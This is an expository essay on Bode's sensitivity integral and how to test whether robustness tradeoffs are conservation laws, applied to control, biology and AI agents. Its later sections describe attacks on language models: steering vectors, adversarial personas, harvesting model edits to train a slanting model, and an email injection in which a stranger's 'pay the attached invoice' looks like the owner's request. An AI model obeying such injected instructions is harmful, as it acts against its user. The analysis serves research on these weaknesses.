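# How to tell whether a robustness tradeoff in learning and language-model agents is a conservation law

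## Bode's sensitivity integral and the waterbed effect

Feedback control is the branch of engineering that deals with systems, such as thermostats and cruise control, that measure their own output and use the measurement to correct it. A feedback system is robust when it keeps working despite outside disturbances and errors in the designer's model of it. Control engineers have known since the 1940s that robustness has limits no design can remove. The best known, Bode's sensitivity integral, has the form of a conservation law because a certain total, taken over all frequencies, is the same for every controller in a wide class. If feedback suppresses disturbances in one range of frequencies, it amplifies them in another. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because a waterbed pressed down on one side rises on the other.

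People similarly claim that fixing one weakness in an AI agent makes another appear, whether the agent is trained by reinforcement learning or built on a language model. Such a claim may describe a law, or only the designs people have tried so far. Bode's integral is a good standard of comparison because its hypotheses are explicit, its proof is short, and it visibly fails when one of the hypotheses does not hold.

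### The feedback loop

A feedback loop consists of a plant, which the designer cannot change, and a controller, which the designer chooses. The plant might be an airframe with its engines and control surfaces, and the controller turns measurements into commands for it. Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin (1997), in *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control*, treat a limit as fundamental when it depends on the plant alone and so holds for every controller. Schuster (2025) concludes in *Multivariable Robust Control* that if a plant does not permit acceptable control, a better controller will not help, though moving a sensor or adding an actuator might.

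Both parts are causal, which means their output at any moment depends only on what has already happened. In Bode's theory they are also linear, so doubling the input doubles the output, and time-invariant, so the same input gives the same response tomorrow as today. A sine wave that enters such a system comes out as a sine wave of the same frequency, changed only in size and timing, so an engineer can describe the system one frequency at a time. This description is called the transfer function, and it is a function of a complex variable s. Its value at s = jω, where j is the square root of −1, gives the gain and the delay at frequency ω, in radians per second. For most of the systems below, the transfer function is one polynomial in s divided by another. The roots of the numerator are its zeros, and the roots of the denominator are its poles. A pole at −2 produces a response that decays like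 e^(−2t), while a pole at +2 produces one that grows like e^(2t), so a pole with a positive real part makes a system unstable.

Let L be the product of the plant's and the controller's transfer functions, the gain that a signal picks up in one trip around the loop. Suppose that the output y should stay at zero and that a disturbance d, a gust of wind for instance, pushes it away. The controller reacts to the error −y, so y = d − Ly, and therefore

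y = S·d, with S = 1/(1 + L).

Without feedback, y would equal d, so the sensitivity |S| is the factor by which feedback shrinks the disturbance (|S| < 1) or amplifies it (|S| > 1). When L = 9, feedback cuts the disturbance to a tenth. When L = −0.5, feedback doubles the disturbance, because the correction arrives half a cycle late and pushes in the same direction.

Chen notes in *Essentials of Control Systems* that S and T = L/(1 + L), which carries sensor noise to the output, add up to 1 at every frequency. The loop therefore passes sensor noise almost in full at frequencies where it rejects disturbances well. This tradeoff holds at each frequency separately, whereas Bode's result links the values of S at different frequencies.

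### The integral and its hypotheses

Suppose that L has at least two more poles than zeros, that the closed loop is stable, and that no zero of the controller cancels an unstable pole of the plant (or the reverse). Then

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π · Σ Re(pᵢ),

where the pᵢ are the poles of L with positive real part and Re(pᵢ) is that real part. Unstable poles in the controller count as well as those in the plant. If L is stable the right-hand side is zero. The logarithm is negative where feedback suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so for a stable L the two areas on a plot of ln|S| against ω are equal. Each unstable pole adds to the amplification.

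Hendrik Bode developed relations of this kind for feedback amplifiers and published them in a 1945 book. Isaac Horowitz brought them into control design in the 1960s, and James Freudenberg and Douglas Looze extended them to unstable plants in the 1980s. Stein (2003), in the printed version of a 1989 lecture, proposed reading the integrals as conservation laws. He called the conserved quantity "dirt" and compared the control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it.

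The law applies to every linear time-invariant controller that stabilises the loop, regardless of the design method. Bounds for arbitrary causal controllers, including nonlinear ones, need a different argument.

### Why it holds

Bode's result follows mostly from causality and stability. A causal system's response h(t) to a brief kick at time zero is zero before the kick, so its transfer function is the integral of e^(−st)·h(t) over positive times only. If the system is also stable, the response dies away and the integral converges for every s in the right half-plane, where the real part of s is positive. The transfer function is then analytic there, meaning it is smooth in the sense of complex calculus and has no poles. S is analytic there because the closed loop is causal and stable.

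Suppose first that L is stable. Since S = 1/(1 + L), S can be zero only at a pole of L, and a stable L has no poles in the right half-plane. S has no poles there either, so ln S is analytic. By Cauchy's theorem, the integral of ln S is then zero around the closed curve that runs up the imaginary axis from −jR to jR and returns along a semicircle of radius R through the right half-plane. Far from the origin, L behaves like c/s² for some constant c, or decays faster, so ln S ≈ −L has size at most about |c|/R² on the semicircle. The semicircle has length πR, so it contributes at most about π|c|/R, which vanishes as R grows. The integral along the whole imaginary axis must therefore be zero. The phases at ω and −ω cancel and the log-magnitudes add, so ∫₀^∞ ln|S| dω = 0.

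One step of the derivation fails if there is an unstable pole p, taken as real for simplicity, because S is zero at p and ln S is infinite there. To fix this, we write S as (s − p)/(s + p) times a remainder that has no zero at p. The first factor has magnitude 1 at every frequency, so the remainder has the same magnitude as S along the imaginary axis. But the logarithm of the remainder falls off like 2p/s, which is too slow for the semicircle's contribution to vanish, and this leaves a term πp. Seron and colleagues get the same term by making the curve go around the singularity.

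The argument requires causality. Schuster notes that a controller with access to the future can achieve perfect control even of a plant with a time delay. This is practical in robotics, where the path to follow is often known beforehand. For a causal controller and a delay of θ seconds, his ideal response gives S = 1 − e^(−θs), whose magnitude rises to 2 at ω = π/θ.

### An example in numbers

Suppose that L is stable and the designer wants to cut disturbances tenfold (|S| = 0.1) at every frequency up to 10 rad/s. The area of suppression is 10 × ln 10, about 23. An equal area of amplification must appear above 10 rad/s, and its height depends on the width of the band available for it. If it is spread evenly from 10 to 100 rad/s, ln|S| is 23/90 over that band and |S| is about 1.29. If it is spread evenly from 10 to only 20 rad/s, ln|S| is 2.3 and |S| is 10, so disturbances in that band come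 out ten times larger than with no feedback.

An unstable pole at 5 rad/s adds 5π, about 15.7, to the area, for a total of 38.7. |S| then rises to about 1.54 over the wider band and 48 over the narrower one.

| Band that takes the amplification | Sensitivity in that band, stable L | Sensitivity in that band, unstable pole at 5 rad/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 rad/s | 10 | 48 |
| 10 to 40 rad/s | 2.15 | 3.64 |
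| 10 to 100 rad/s | 1.29 | 1.54 |
| 10 to 1,000 rad/s | 1.02 | 1.04 |

These are best cases because a flat plateau has the lowest peak for a given area. A real loop peaks higher, since its sensitivity cannot jump from 0.1 to 1.29 at a single frequency. The integral is taken over ω, but engineers usually plot S on a logarithmic frequency axis, where the stretch from 10 to 100 looks as wide as the stretch from 1 to 10 but holds ten times as much area at the same height.

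### Removing a hypothesis

The requirement of two more poles than zeros looks like a technicality, yet the law depends on it. Take L = k/(s + 1) with k positive, which has one pole and no zeros. Then S = (s + 1)/(s + 1 + k), and

|S(jω)|² = (ω² + 1)/(ω² + (1 + k)²),

which is below 1 at every frequency. With k = 9 the sensitivity is 0.1 at very low frequencies and 0.71 at 10 rad/s, and it approaches 1 from below. Nothing rises anywhere. The proof fails at the semicircle, because L now falls off like k/s and the contribution no longer vanishes. Chen gives the formula for loops with exactly one excess pole, and here it yields −πk/2, or about −14 for k = 9. (Seron and colleagues work the same example and print −k, but their own theorem also gives −πk/2.) The total is now something that the designer chooses: a larger k makes it more negative, without limit.

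In *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019) explain the difference through the poles. They show that for a stable L with more poles than zeros, the integral equals π/2 times the amount by which feedback shifts the sum of the poles. In the one-pole loop, feedback moves the pole from −1 to −(1 + k), a shift of −k. When L has two or more excess poles, feedback can move the individual poles without changing their sum, so the integral is zero. Their example L = (s + 1)/s² has one excess pole and an integral of −π/2, and its sensitivity still exceeds 1 at every frequency above 1 rad/s. Such a loop therefore has a tradeoff even though its integral is not fixed.

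Schuster explains the two-pole case geometrically. The sensitivity is 1 divided by the distance from L(jω) to the point −1 in the complex plane, so it exceeds 1 whenever L(jω) lies within distance 1 of that point. As the frequency rises, the delay from each excess pole approaches a quarter of a cycle. Two excess poles therefore bring L(jω) towards the origin from the left, through the disc of radius 1 around −1. The loop k/(s + 1) has only one excess pole, so its delay never exceeds a quarter of a cycle and L(jω) stays on the right, outside the disc.

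Physical loops nearly always have the second pole. Chen notes that motors commonly take a torque as input and deliver a velocity or a position. Actuators and sensors also add lags. If the loop 9/(s + 1) acts through an actuator that has a pole at −100 and leaves the low-frequency gain unchanged, the integral returns to zero. The sensitivity then exceeds 1 above 23 rad/s and peaks at 1.06. With a slower actuator, whose pole is at −20, it peaks at 1.22, near 19 rad/s.

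### Why bandwidth matters

The bottom row of the table shows that the integral alone need not hurt, because a designer with unlimited frequencies could spread the amplification into as thin a layer as desired. Stein points out that a thin layer is much harder to build than it looks. Holding |S| just above 1 over a wide band forces L(jω) to trace an almost exact circle around −1. The loop gain must then be accurate as well as small at high frequencies, and physical systems are not accurate there because structures flex, computers sample at finite rates, and power is limited.

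Stein therefore defines the available bandwidth as the frequency up to which the designer can keep L close to its intended value. Beyond it, the designer can guarantee only that L shrinks fast enough. Seron and colleagues show that if |L| is at most δ at the frequency ωₐ, with δ below one half, and falls at least as fast as 1/ω² above it, then the area above ωₐ is at most 1.5·δ·ωₐ. For ωₐ = 100 rad/s and δ = 0.02, this bound is 3, while the example above requires an area of 23. At least 20 must therefore lie between 10 and 100 rad/s, so |S| must reach at least 1.25 somewhere in that band.

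Balancing a stick on the palm shows the effect. An upright stick with its mass at the tip has an unstable pole at √(g/l), where g is the acceleration of gravity and l the length, so shorter sticks fall faster. Stein takes a person's available bandwidth as about 2 Hz, or 12.6 rad/s, and assumes constant sensitivity across that band. Bode's integral then gives a sensitivity of 2.2 for a one-metre stick and 4.2 for a 30-centimetre one. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, start from a reaction delay of 0.3 seconds and a bound on T. If the person watches the tip, their formula gives a worst-case amplification of sensor noise of at least 2.6 for the longer stick and at least 5.6 for the shorter. Both calculations leave out how the brain chooses its movements, but both imply that shorter sticks are harder to balance, which anyone can check with a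 telescopic pointer.

The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, posed the same problem at full scale. Its unstable pole lay at about 6 rad/s, and Stein put the available bandwidth at 40 rad/s. If the loop performs well up to 3 rad/s, the integral gives a peak sensitivity of at least about 1.75. A loop Stein derived from this sensitivity shape could tolerate 35 degrees of extra phase lag before going unstable, but the military specification required 45. Several design teams had failed to meet that specification, and the aircraft flew only after the authorities relaxed it.

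In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer (2025) revisited this case with detailed linear models of the aircraft. For one flight condition, with an unstable pole at 3.05 rad/s, he computed the integral for three versions of the loop: a basic one, one with the pitch-rate sensor and filters included, and one with extra compensation in the controller. The peak sensitivity differed among them, but the integral was 3.0517π each time.

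The bandwidth figure did not hold up as well. Stein had treated it as a property of the hardware, limited by structural vibration and the computer's sampling rate. Grauer found that the first structural modes began near 70 rad/s, and that the 40 rad/s came mainly from the interaction of a slow actuator with the controller. The effective value went from 25 to 16 to 40 rad/s across the three versions. The predicted peak depends exponentially on this number, so errors in it matter a great deal. Grauer also studied the X-59, a supersonic aircraft designed for a quiet sonic boom, and found that a bandwidth guessed from the hardware predicted better robustness than the aircraft's models showed. He concluded that the method gives insight but is too imprecise for design.

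In some loops the limit on bandwidth is exact and needs no estimate. One example is a loop whose plant has a zero in the right half-plane, which makes the output first move the wrong way after a command. For a real zero at q and a stable L, ln|S| still integrates to zero when weighted by q/(q² + ω²), which fades above q. Amplification at high frequencies then adds almost nothing to the integral, so spreading it thinly there can no longer keep the peak low. This version does not require the two excess poles. Seron and colleagues use it to derive a lower bound on the peak. For the same tenfold reduction up to 10 rad/s, the peak must be at least 1.17 with a zero at 100 rad/s, at least 10 with a zero at 10 rad/s, and at least 244 with a zero at 5 rad/s.

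The other case is a loop that runs in discrete steps, as every digital controller does. The highest frequency is then π radians per step, where a signal flips sign at every step, so there are no higher frequencies over which to spread the amplification. Chen gives the discrete version of the law: for a stable L with at least one step of delay, the integral of ln|S| from 0 to π is zero, with no condition on excess poles. The one-pole loop, which avoided the waterbed effect in continuous time, is therefore subject to it here. Take L = 0.4/(z − 0.5), where z replaces s and multiplying by 1/z means a delay of one step. The sensitivity is 0.56 for a constant disturbance and 1.36 for one that alternates at every step.

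## State the claim: what must be written down before a tradeoff can be a law

Bode's result fits a sentence with six blanks:

For every controller in class C, with plant P and disturbance class D, the total of quantity Q over index I is at least T.

The disturbance class is the set of outside influences the system must withstand, and the index is the variable along which the tradeoff runs. The entries for Bode's case are as follows.

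| Blank | Entry for Bode's integral |
|---|---|
| Controllers C | Linear, time-invariant, stabilising, with no cancelled unstable poles, and leaving L with at least two more poles than zeros |
| Plant P | One fixed linear plant |
| Disturbances D | Any disturbance added to the output |
| Quantity Q | The logarithm of the sensitivity |
| Index I | Frequency, from zero to infinity |
| Floor T | π times the sum of the real parts of the plant's unstable poles |

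The sentence has "at least" in it because unstable poles in the controller raise the total above T.

### What each blank excludes

A claim without a class C is usually a claim about the designs people have tried. Once the class is written down, anyone can search it for a member that beats the bound. The choice of class can also determine whether a bound exists. For the plant 1/(s + 1), the class of all stabilising linear controllers has no floor, because it includes every constant gain. If the class contains only controllers whose gain falls off at least as fast as 1/s at high frequencies, the floor is zero.

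The entry for P specifies what the designer may not change. Moving a sensor, as Schuster suggests for hopeless plants, creates a new plant, and the law still holds for the old one. Similarly, if a tradeoff disappears when engineers collect better training data, it was at most a law about the old data.

Doyle, a control theorist at Caltech, defined robustness in lecture slides from 2006 as the invariance of a [property] of a [system] to a [set of perturbations], with the brackets marking slots to fill. Some questions can't be answered until the perturbations are specified, such as whether modularity makes a system more robust. Holme (2011), in *Metabolic Robustness and Network Modularity*, generated artificial chemical reaction systems and varied how modular they were, meaning how cleanly each split into weakly connected parts. More modular systems were more robust to changes in the concentrations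 of their chemicals and less robust to changes in their enzymes.

The choice of Q matters because a total can be fixed on one scale and free to change on another. Suppose a discrete-time loop has sensitivity |S| = 0.5 over half its frequencies and 2 over the other half. The average of ln|S| is zero, as it is without feedback, but the average of |S| is 1.25. If the two values are 0.1 and 10 instead, the average of ln|S| is still zero, but the average of |S| is 5.05. The average of |S| is therefore not conserved, although the average of ln|S| is.

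A claim with an open index cannot be refuted, because a defender can always suppose that any missing amplification went somewhere nobody measured. The author must therefore fix a complete index before taking the measurements. T must also follow from the plant and the disturbances alone, because a number that the designer can change is not a limit.

### Three grades of claim

A fixed total is the same number for every controller in the class, as Bode's integral is when the controller is stable.

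A proved frontier is a weaker kind of statement, but it can be just as useful. It is a curve in the space of two or more measures that no controller in the class can cross, though controllers may fall short of it by any amount. For example, in the loop with a right-half-plane zero at q, if a stable L must cut disturbances by a factor r at all frequencies up to q, the peak sensitivity is at least r. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (2020) proves that a network with linear dynamics cannot combine low fragility with high responsiveness to legitimate control. Fragility there depends on the smallest change in link strengths that makes the network unstable.

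A correlation among existing systems does not establish a conservation law. In *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008) analysed three models of the cell cycle to test the idea that highly evolved networks resist some perturbations and are very sensitive to others. A positive result in such a test describes the networks that evolution produced, but a network without the weakness might still be possible. Likewise, the loss of accuracy that often comes with making image classifiers robust is only a correlation until someone proves that the loss is unavoidable.

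The grades differ in what a single counterexample implies. A system that breaks a correlation is an outlier, but a controller that performs beyond a proved frontier means that either the proof is wrong or the system violates one of the proof's hypotheses. The engineer can then check each hypothesis against the system.

### Two conditions against emptiness

To be useful, a true bound must also rule out a result that somebody wants. Bode's integral does this only when combined with a limit on bandwidth.

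Some controller must also come close to the bound. Otherwise, the gap between the bound and the best known design may be due to a loose theorem. In his 2011 lecture *Universal laws and architectures*, Doyle gave two possible explanations for this gap, bad theory and bad architectures. His 2006 slides list "achievable" next to "hard bounds" among the features of a good theory.

A plant with a zero at q and an unstable pole at p, both real, meets this condition exactly. The average of ln|S| over frequency, weighted by q/(q² + ω²), is then at least ln((q + p)/|q − p|), so the peak sensitivity is at least (q + p)/|q − p|. For q = 2 and p = 1, that bound is 3. If the plant is (2 − s)/(s − 1) and the controller is a constant gain of 2/3, the sensitivity is 3(s − 1)/(s + 1), whose magnitude is 3 at every frequency. Even a constant gain reaches the bound, and no controller can have a lower peak.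 If the zero moves to 1.1, the lowest possible peak rises to 21.

### Universal conservation laws for complex systems

Doyle has long argued that robustness and fragility come together in every highly organised system. For example, immune systems protect against infection but can cause autoimmune disease, and the regeneration that repairs tissue can lead to cancer. He thinks greater complexity can increase robustness, but that conservation laws make some fragility unavoidable, and that a designer who knows these laws can achieve a net benefit. *Architecture, constraints, and behavior* (Doyle and Csete, 2011) applies this framework to neuroscience using familiar case studies. In a 2011 lecture, Doyle added that the most universal of these laws are largely independent of physics, and acknowledged that scepticism about this was warranted.

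Doyle had theorems to support him. One extends Bode's integral, in discrete time, to any causal controller that responds at least one step late, including nonlinear ones, but it holds over a narrower D. Because the sensitivity of a nonlinear loop depends on the disturbance, Doyle defines it as the ratio of the error's spectrum to the spectrum of one particular disturbance. His proof that the total of ln|S| is at least zero then requires that the disturbance's transform have no zeros outside the unit circle.

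A small example shows why. Let the disturbance be 1 at the first step, 2 at the second and nothing afterwards. Its transform is 1 + 2/z, which has a zero at −2, so the theorem does not apply. A controller that knows the pattern can wait for the 1, cancel the 2 and stop. Only the 1 gets through, and the sensitivity is 1/|1 + 2e^(−jω)|, which runs from one third at the lowest frequency to 1 at the highest. The total is −π ln 2, about −2.2, and no frequency is amplified. With the order reversed, 2 and then 1, the zero lies at −0.5 and no causal controller that acts a step late can bring the total below zero. In the first case the controller can use the small value to predict the large one. Similarly, in Doyle's theorem on remote sensors, a sensor that reports disturbances early enough lowers the floor by as much as the capacity of its communication channel.

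The other theorem concerns glycolysis, the pathway by which cells turn sugar into ATP, the molecule that carries their energy. In *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency*, Chandra, Buzi and Doyle (2011) derived a hard tradeoff for a two-state model of it. The pathway must use some ATP to make more, and this self-dependence, called autocatalysis, gives the plant a right-half-plane zero. The bound is the weighted one above, with q and p determined by the amount and complexity of the enzymes. A cell can thus become more robust by making more enzyme or more complex enzymes, but both take resources. According to the 2011 lecture, the tradeoff is absent without autocatalysis, which is a point in its favour because it shows where the law stops applying. Chandra and colleagues also argued that the tradeoff's essential features hold for any autocatalytic network.

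Every part of the claim has been specified for these cases, but most parts are missing for "complex systems" in general. For example, nobody has named a quantity that adds infections avoided to autoimmune disease incurred, a range over which to add them, or a lower bound on the sum. Doyle put a question mark after "Quantitative" on his chart of such pairs, and he used the label "Claim (or irresponsible speculation?)" for the idea that his theorem captures what dominates biological complexity.

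In the 2011 lecture, Doyle quotes reviewers who objected that biological systems are too diverse for universal laws. This objection is weak against the theorems, since a bound over a class holds for all its members, however diverse. It has more force against the general claim, which does not specify the class. Doyle has a family of bounds, each with its own hypotheses, and a conjecture that they account for most of what matters in organisms and technology.

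### Conservation of fragility in biological networks

Hans Westerhoff's group made a much more exact claim. Westerhoff told a conference that the fragilities of all the proteins in a network always add up to one, so making one protein less fragile must make others more fragile (Science News, *Finding health in fragility*). The protein RAF is overactive in many cancers and seems an obvious drug target, but his team found it less fragile in cancerous cells than in healthy ones. He concluded that a drug against RAF would do more harm to healthy tissue. A neighbouring protein had become more fragile in the cancerous cells and made a better target.

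He, Fromion and Westerhoff (2013), in *(Im)Perfect robustness and adaptation of metabolic networks*, define fragility as the control coefficient ∂ln J/∂ln eⱼ, the percentage by which a flux J changes when the activity eⱼ of one enzyme rises by one percent. Robustness is its reciprocal. The sum of fragilities includes every catalysed process in the network, even those outside the pathway under study.

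The total follows from a change of units. Westerhoff (2023), in *Summation Laws in Biological Systems*, points out that an observer who measures time in minutes rather than hours finds all rates 60 times smaller, though nothing physical has changed. Equivalently, if every enzyme worked λ times faster, the steady-state flux would be λ times larger:

J(λe₁, λe₂, …) = λ·J(e₁, e₂, …).

Differentiating with respect to ln λ at λ = 1 gives Σⱼ ∂ln J/∂ln eⱼ = 1. A steady-state concentration has no time in its units, so its coefficients add up to zero. *The Roles of APC and Axin Derived from Experimental and Theoretical Analysis* (2003), a study of a signalling pathway, gives the same explanation, that multiplying all rate constants by one factor leaves the concentrations unchanged.

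The result is therefore an identity of the model. It holds for well-designed and badly designed networks alike, and a measurement on an organism could contradict it only by showing that the list of activities was incomplete or that another assumption had failed. Westerhoff notes that the laws depend on the logarithmic definition of control and on a complete set of activities. The RAF result, by contrast, is an empirical finding about where the fragility sits in a cancerous cell, since the sum rule guarantees only that it sits somewhere.

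Every blank in the form is filled. P is any steady-state network of the kind described, C is any regulation the network may contain, D is a small proportional change in one activity at a time, and the total is exactly 1 for a flux. The law fixes the sum of the fragilities but not the average robustness. For example, two enzymes in a row with flux J = 1/(1/e₁ + 1/e₂) have fragilities of 0.8 and 0.2 when e₁ = 1 and e₂ = 4. Doubling e₁ changes the fragilities to 0.67 and 0.33, and the sum stays at 1. The robustnesses, which are the reciprocals of the fragilities, go from 1.25 and 5 to 1.5 and 3, so their average falls from 3.1 to 2.3 even though the flux has become more robust to changes in e₁. *Trade-off of dynamic fragility but not of robustness in metabolic pathways* (2013), a study of many pathway models by Westerhoff's group, reports the opposite case, in which a flux can become less robust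 to one step while its average robustness rises.

A designer can do better still against random variation by spreading the fragility over many enzymes. If 100 enzymes each have a fragility of 0.01, and their activities vary independently by 1 percent, the flux varies by about 0.1 percent. If one enzyme has all the fragility, the flux varies by 1 percent. The fragilities sum to 1 in both networks, so a fixed sum does not rule out making the flux ten times steadier. Henrik Kacser and James Burns used this dilution in 1981 to explain genetic dominance by the small share of control that an average enzyme has.

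The rule that concentration coefficients sum to zero is an even weaker constraint, because perfect robustness satisfies it. He and colleagues show that if a cell breaks down an enzyme at a rate independent of the enzyme's concentration, feedback through gene expression can make the supply and demand coefficients of a product's concentration both exactly zero. Real cells seldom achieve this because growth dilutes every protein in proportion to its concentration. In a simulated pathway, a 20 percent change in one enzyme's rate left the end product unchanged in the ideal case and shifted it by 3 or 4 percent in two less ideal cases. Keeping the product this stable required large changes in enzyme levels, and He and colleagues note that a tradeoff across frequencies remains. That tradeoff is Bode's limit, which does not follow from the sum rule.

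### The AI alignment paradox

Alignment means making an AI system act on intended values. In *The AI Alignment Paradox*, a 2025 opinion column in Communications of the ACM, Robert West and Roland Aydin argued that better alignment may make it easier to turn a model to the opposite values. To represent what is good, a model must also represent what is bad. Training that sharpens this distinction separates it from everything else the model represents, so an adversary may be able to reverse it without changing the rest of the model's behaviour.

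West and Aydin describe three routes. An adversary with access to a language model's internals can add a steering vector, a fixed direction in the space of the model's internal states that separates one kind of answer from another. An adversary with access only to the prompt can push the model into a bad persona, and they argue that such personas are easier to call up when the model distinguishes good from bad more sharply. The third route leaves the model unchanged and edits its answers. A model that refuses to slant a neutral sentence will still remove the slant from a biased one, so an adversary can collect many such pairs, reverse them, and train a second model to add the slant. The better the first model is at removing bias, the better the training data.

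West and Aydin hedge this with "may" throughout and ask other researchers to formalise it. The form shows how much there is to do:

- **Controllers.** At one point in a 2024 preprint, *The AI Alignment Paradox* (2024), they place the challenge in "all AI alignment endeavors", but the argument in both versions concerns today's mainstream methods. Aydin and West do not seem to believe in a limit on all methods. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, with West among them, propose rewriting the training text so that a model learns values from the first token onward, and they expect such values to be harder to subvert. They report no experiments, so the proposal narrows the claim without testing it.
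- **Plant and disturbances.** The three routes need different access, and only one of them tampers with the model itself. The column sets no limit on the adversary's effort. With unlimited retraining, an adversary could presumably turn any model, however well or badly aligned.
- **Quantity, index and floor.** There is no measure of how aligned a model is or how easily it turns, nothing over which to take a total, and no number.

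One way to fill the gaps is to let a be the share of harmful answers when nobody attacks, and b the share under the strongest attack of a fixed size. The paradox then becomes the claim that b is at least T(a) for every training method in C, where T is a function that rises as a falls. A single method in C with b below T(a) would refute it. So far this frontier is a conjecture, supported by a mechanism and some examples.

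In the geometric step of their mechanism, West and Aydin reason that a cleaner separation between good and bad makes steering easier. Bas and Novak (2025) tested this in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, building steering vectors for 50 behaviours in one model, Llama 3.1 8B. How far apart the positive and negative examples lay did not predict how well the steering worked (correlation −0.045, p = 0.76). Averaged over all trials, which included very strong steering, coherence fell to 49 out of 100, against about 88 for plain prompting, so steering was far from changing one trait and leaving the rest alone. In the paradox's favour, misaligned behaviours such as sycophancy and power seeking were among the easiest to steer. The study compares behaviours within one model, whereas the paradox compares better and worse aligned models, so it weakens the reasoning without refuting the conclusion.

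*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports 15 pairings of a model with a concept in which steering along a direction that separated the concept well had the opposite of the intended effect. An adversary could get around this by trying both signs, and the researchers improved their own steering by flipping the sign where needed. Separation and control are evidently different properties, so a proof of the paradox would have to connect them.

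In the editing attack, the editor runs outside the model, so training the model cannot control it, as West and Aydin stress. But an adversary might get equally good pairs from another model, and then this model's alignment would hardly matter. We need to measure how much the editor improves when its data come from a better-aligned source, and the column has no such measurement.

### The checklist

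Before testing a claimed tradeoff, write down:

1. **Plant:** what the designer cannot change.
2. **Disturbances:** the set or distribution of outside influences, with a limit on their size.
3. **Controllers:** the whole class, including what each member can observe and when.
4. **Index:** the complete range over which the tradeoff runs, fixed before anyone measures.
5. **Quantity:** what to add up over that range, and on what scale.
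6. **Floor:** a number or formula that follows from the plant and the disturbances alone.
7. **Grade:** fixed total, proved frontier, or correlation among existing systems.
8. **Bite:** a result that somebody wants and the floor rules out.
9. **Reach:** a controller that comes close to the floor.

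## Fix the plant and the disturbances

A bound over "every controller" is meaningless until its author specifies where the controller ends and the plant begins. Hardware mostly determines this boundary for an aircraft, but the author has to choose it for a software agent. The author also has to specify the class of disturbances, because the same plant can have a limit that no controller can beat under one class and no such limit under another.

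### The plant of a reinforcement-learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect reward. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which at each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, collects a reward, and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The policy may use the whole history of states and actions, so an algorithm that keeps learning while it runs is also a policy.

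An author can hold four parts of this system fixed: the transition probabilities (the dynamics), the sensors, the delay before a measurement arrives, and the limits on what the actuators can do. Consider a cart that should stay at position zero on a track. At each step the controller moves it by u, and then a disturbance moves it by w, which is at most 1 cm in either direction:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

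A controller that measures the position exactly can choose u = −x, which cancels every push except the newest, so the error never exceeds 1 cm. No causal controller can guarantee a smaller error, because each push arrives after the controller has acted. If the measurements are two steps old, three pushes have not yet been measured when the controller acts, and three pushes in the same direction give an error of 3 cm. The other parts of the plant also affect the smallest error a controller can guarantee.

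| Plant | Smallest error any controller can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Exact sensor, no delay | 1 cm |
| Sensor that errs by up to 0.2 cm | 1.2 cm |
| Exact sensor, measurements two steps old | 3 cm |
| The same delay, with a spring that halves the displacement at each step | 1.75 cm |
| Exact sensor, no delay, moves limited to 0.5 cm | None, since steady pushes drive the cart away |

Each row gives a limit that holds for every policy, however it was trained. Fitting a faster sensor moves the system from the third row to the first.

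### Three places to draw the line in a language-model agent

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds prompts, processes answers, calls tools and keeps track of state. An author can draw the line between controller and plant in at least three places.

**The weights are the controller.** The designer may choose any weights, the numbers that training sets. The plant contains the users, the tools and the harness, which acts as the model's sensor because the model receives only the text that the harness puts in its context. A limit in this setup applies to every model that could be used with the same users, tools and harness.

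**The harness is the controller.** The weights are frozen and belong to the plant, as they do for a company that rents a model from a supplier. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the harness turns the current state into a context, the model samples an action from a distribution that depends on this context, and the harness combines the action and its result into the next state. Nothing carries over between the model's steps except through the harness. The paper calls the model the policy and the harness the controller, although the two words mean the same thing in reinforcement learning. *A Control System, a Dataset, and a Recipe* (2026) also treats the harness as a closed-loop controller and tries to optimise it, and *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) applies control theory to harnesses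 around frozen models.

**The training process is the controller.** It acts by updating the weights, with one update per time step, and its plant includes the network's architecture and the people who rate the answers. Mislabelled or poisoned examples are disturbances. *When control meets large language models* (2026) reports that recent surveys describe human preference feedback as a supervisory signal in a closed loop. The loop is closed only during training. An error that the raters cannot see produces no correction, whatever the update rule.

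The choice of harness has a large effect on scores. Zhang and colleagues cite a leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, on which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks under a standard harness and 55.4% under Claude Code. The scores of six leading models under the standard harness spanned only 4.9 points. On a smaller benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one harness and 34% with another. Adding one search tool to the same harness reversed the order of two models.

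They conclude that on long tasks, among models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model. The evidence is good enough to show that a score belongs to a model and harness together. The evidence that the harness matters more is weaker, because the spread among harnesses depends on the selection, and including a deliberately poor one would widen it. Their claim that recovery from errors is a property of the harness and does not improve with the model follows partly from their definitions. A harness can deliver an error message, but the model still has to interpret it.

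### One tradeoff under three lines

Suppose an assistant reads its owner's email and can pay bills, and the harness pastes everything into one block of text without marking who wrote what. The words "pay the attached invoice" may come from the owner or from a stranger's message. The model receives the same text in both cases, so it must obey with the same probability a. Out of 100 requests from the owner and 100 identical ones from strangers, it correctly obeys 100a and correctly ignores 100(1 − a) on average, which makes 100 correct decisions out of 200 for any value of a.

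If the weights are the controller, this is a conservation law with a two-line proof. Better training cannot help, since training cannot put information into the context that the harness left out. (Real strangers often write differently from owners, and the law covers only the requests that look the same.)

If the harness is the controller, the tradeoff is avoidable, because the harness can label each passage with its source. If the labels are right 95% of the time for both kinds of request, a model that follows the label makes 190 correct decisions out of 200, and no model can average more with those labels.

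The reverse can also happen. Suppose the harness already supplies perfect labels but the frozen model ignores them. An engineer who can change only the labels is stuck at 100, but a team that can retrain the model is not. If neither the trainers nor the harness engineers control the whole system, each group can truthfully report a limit that the other could remove.

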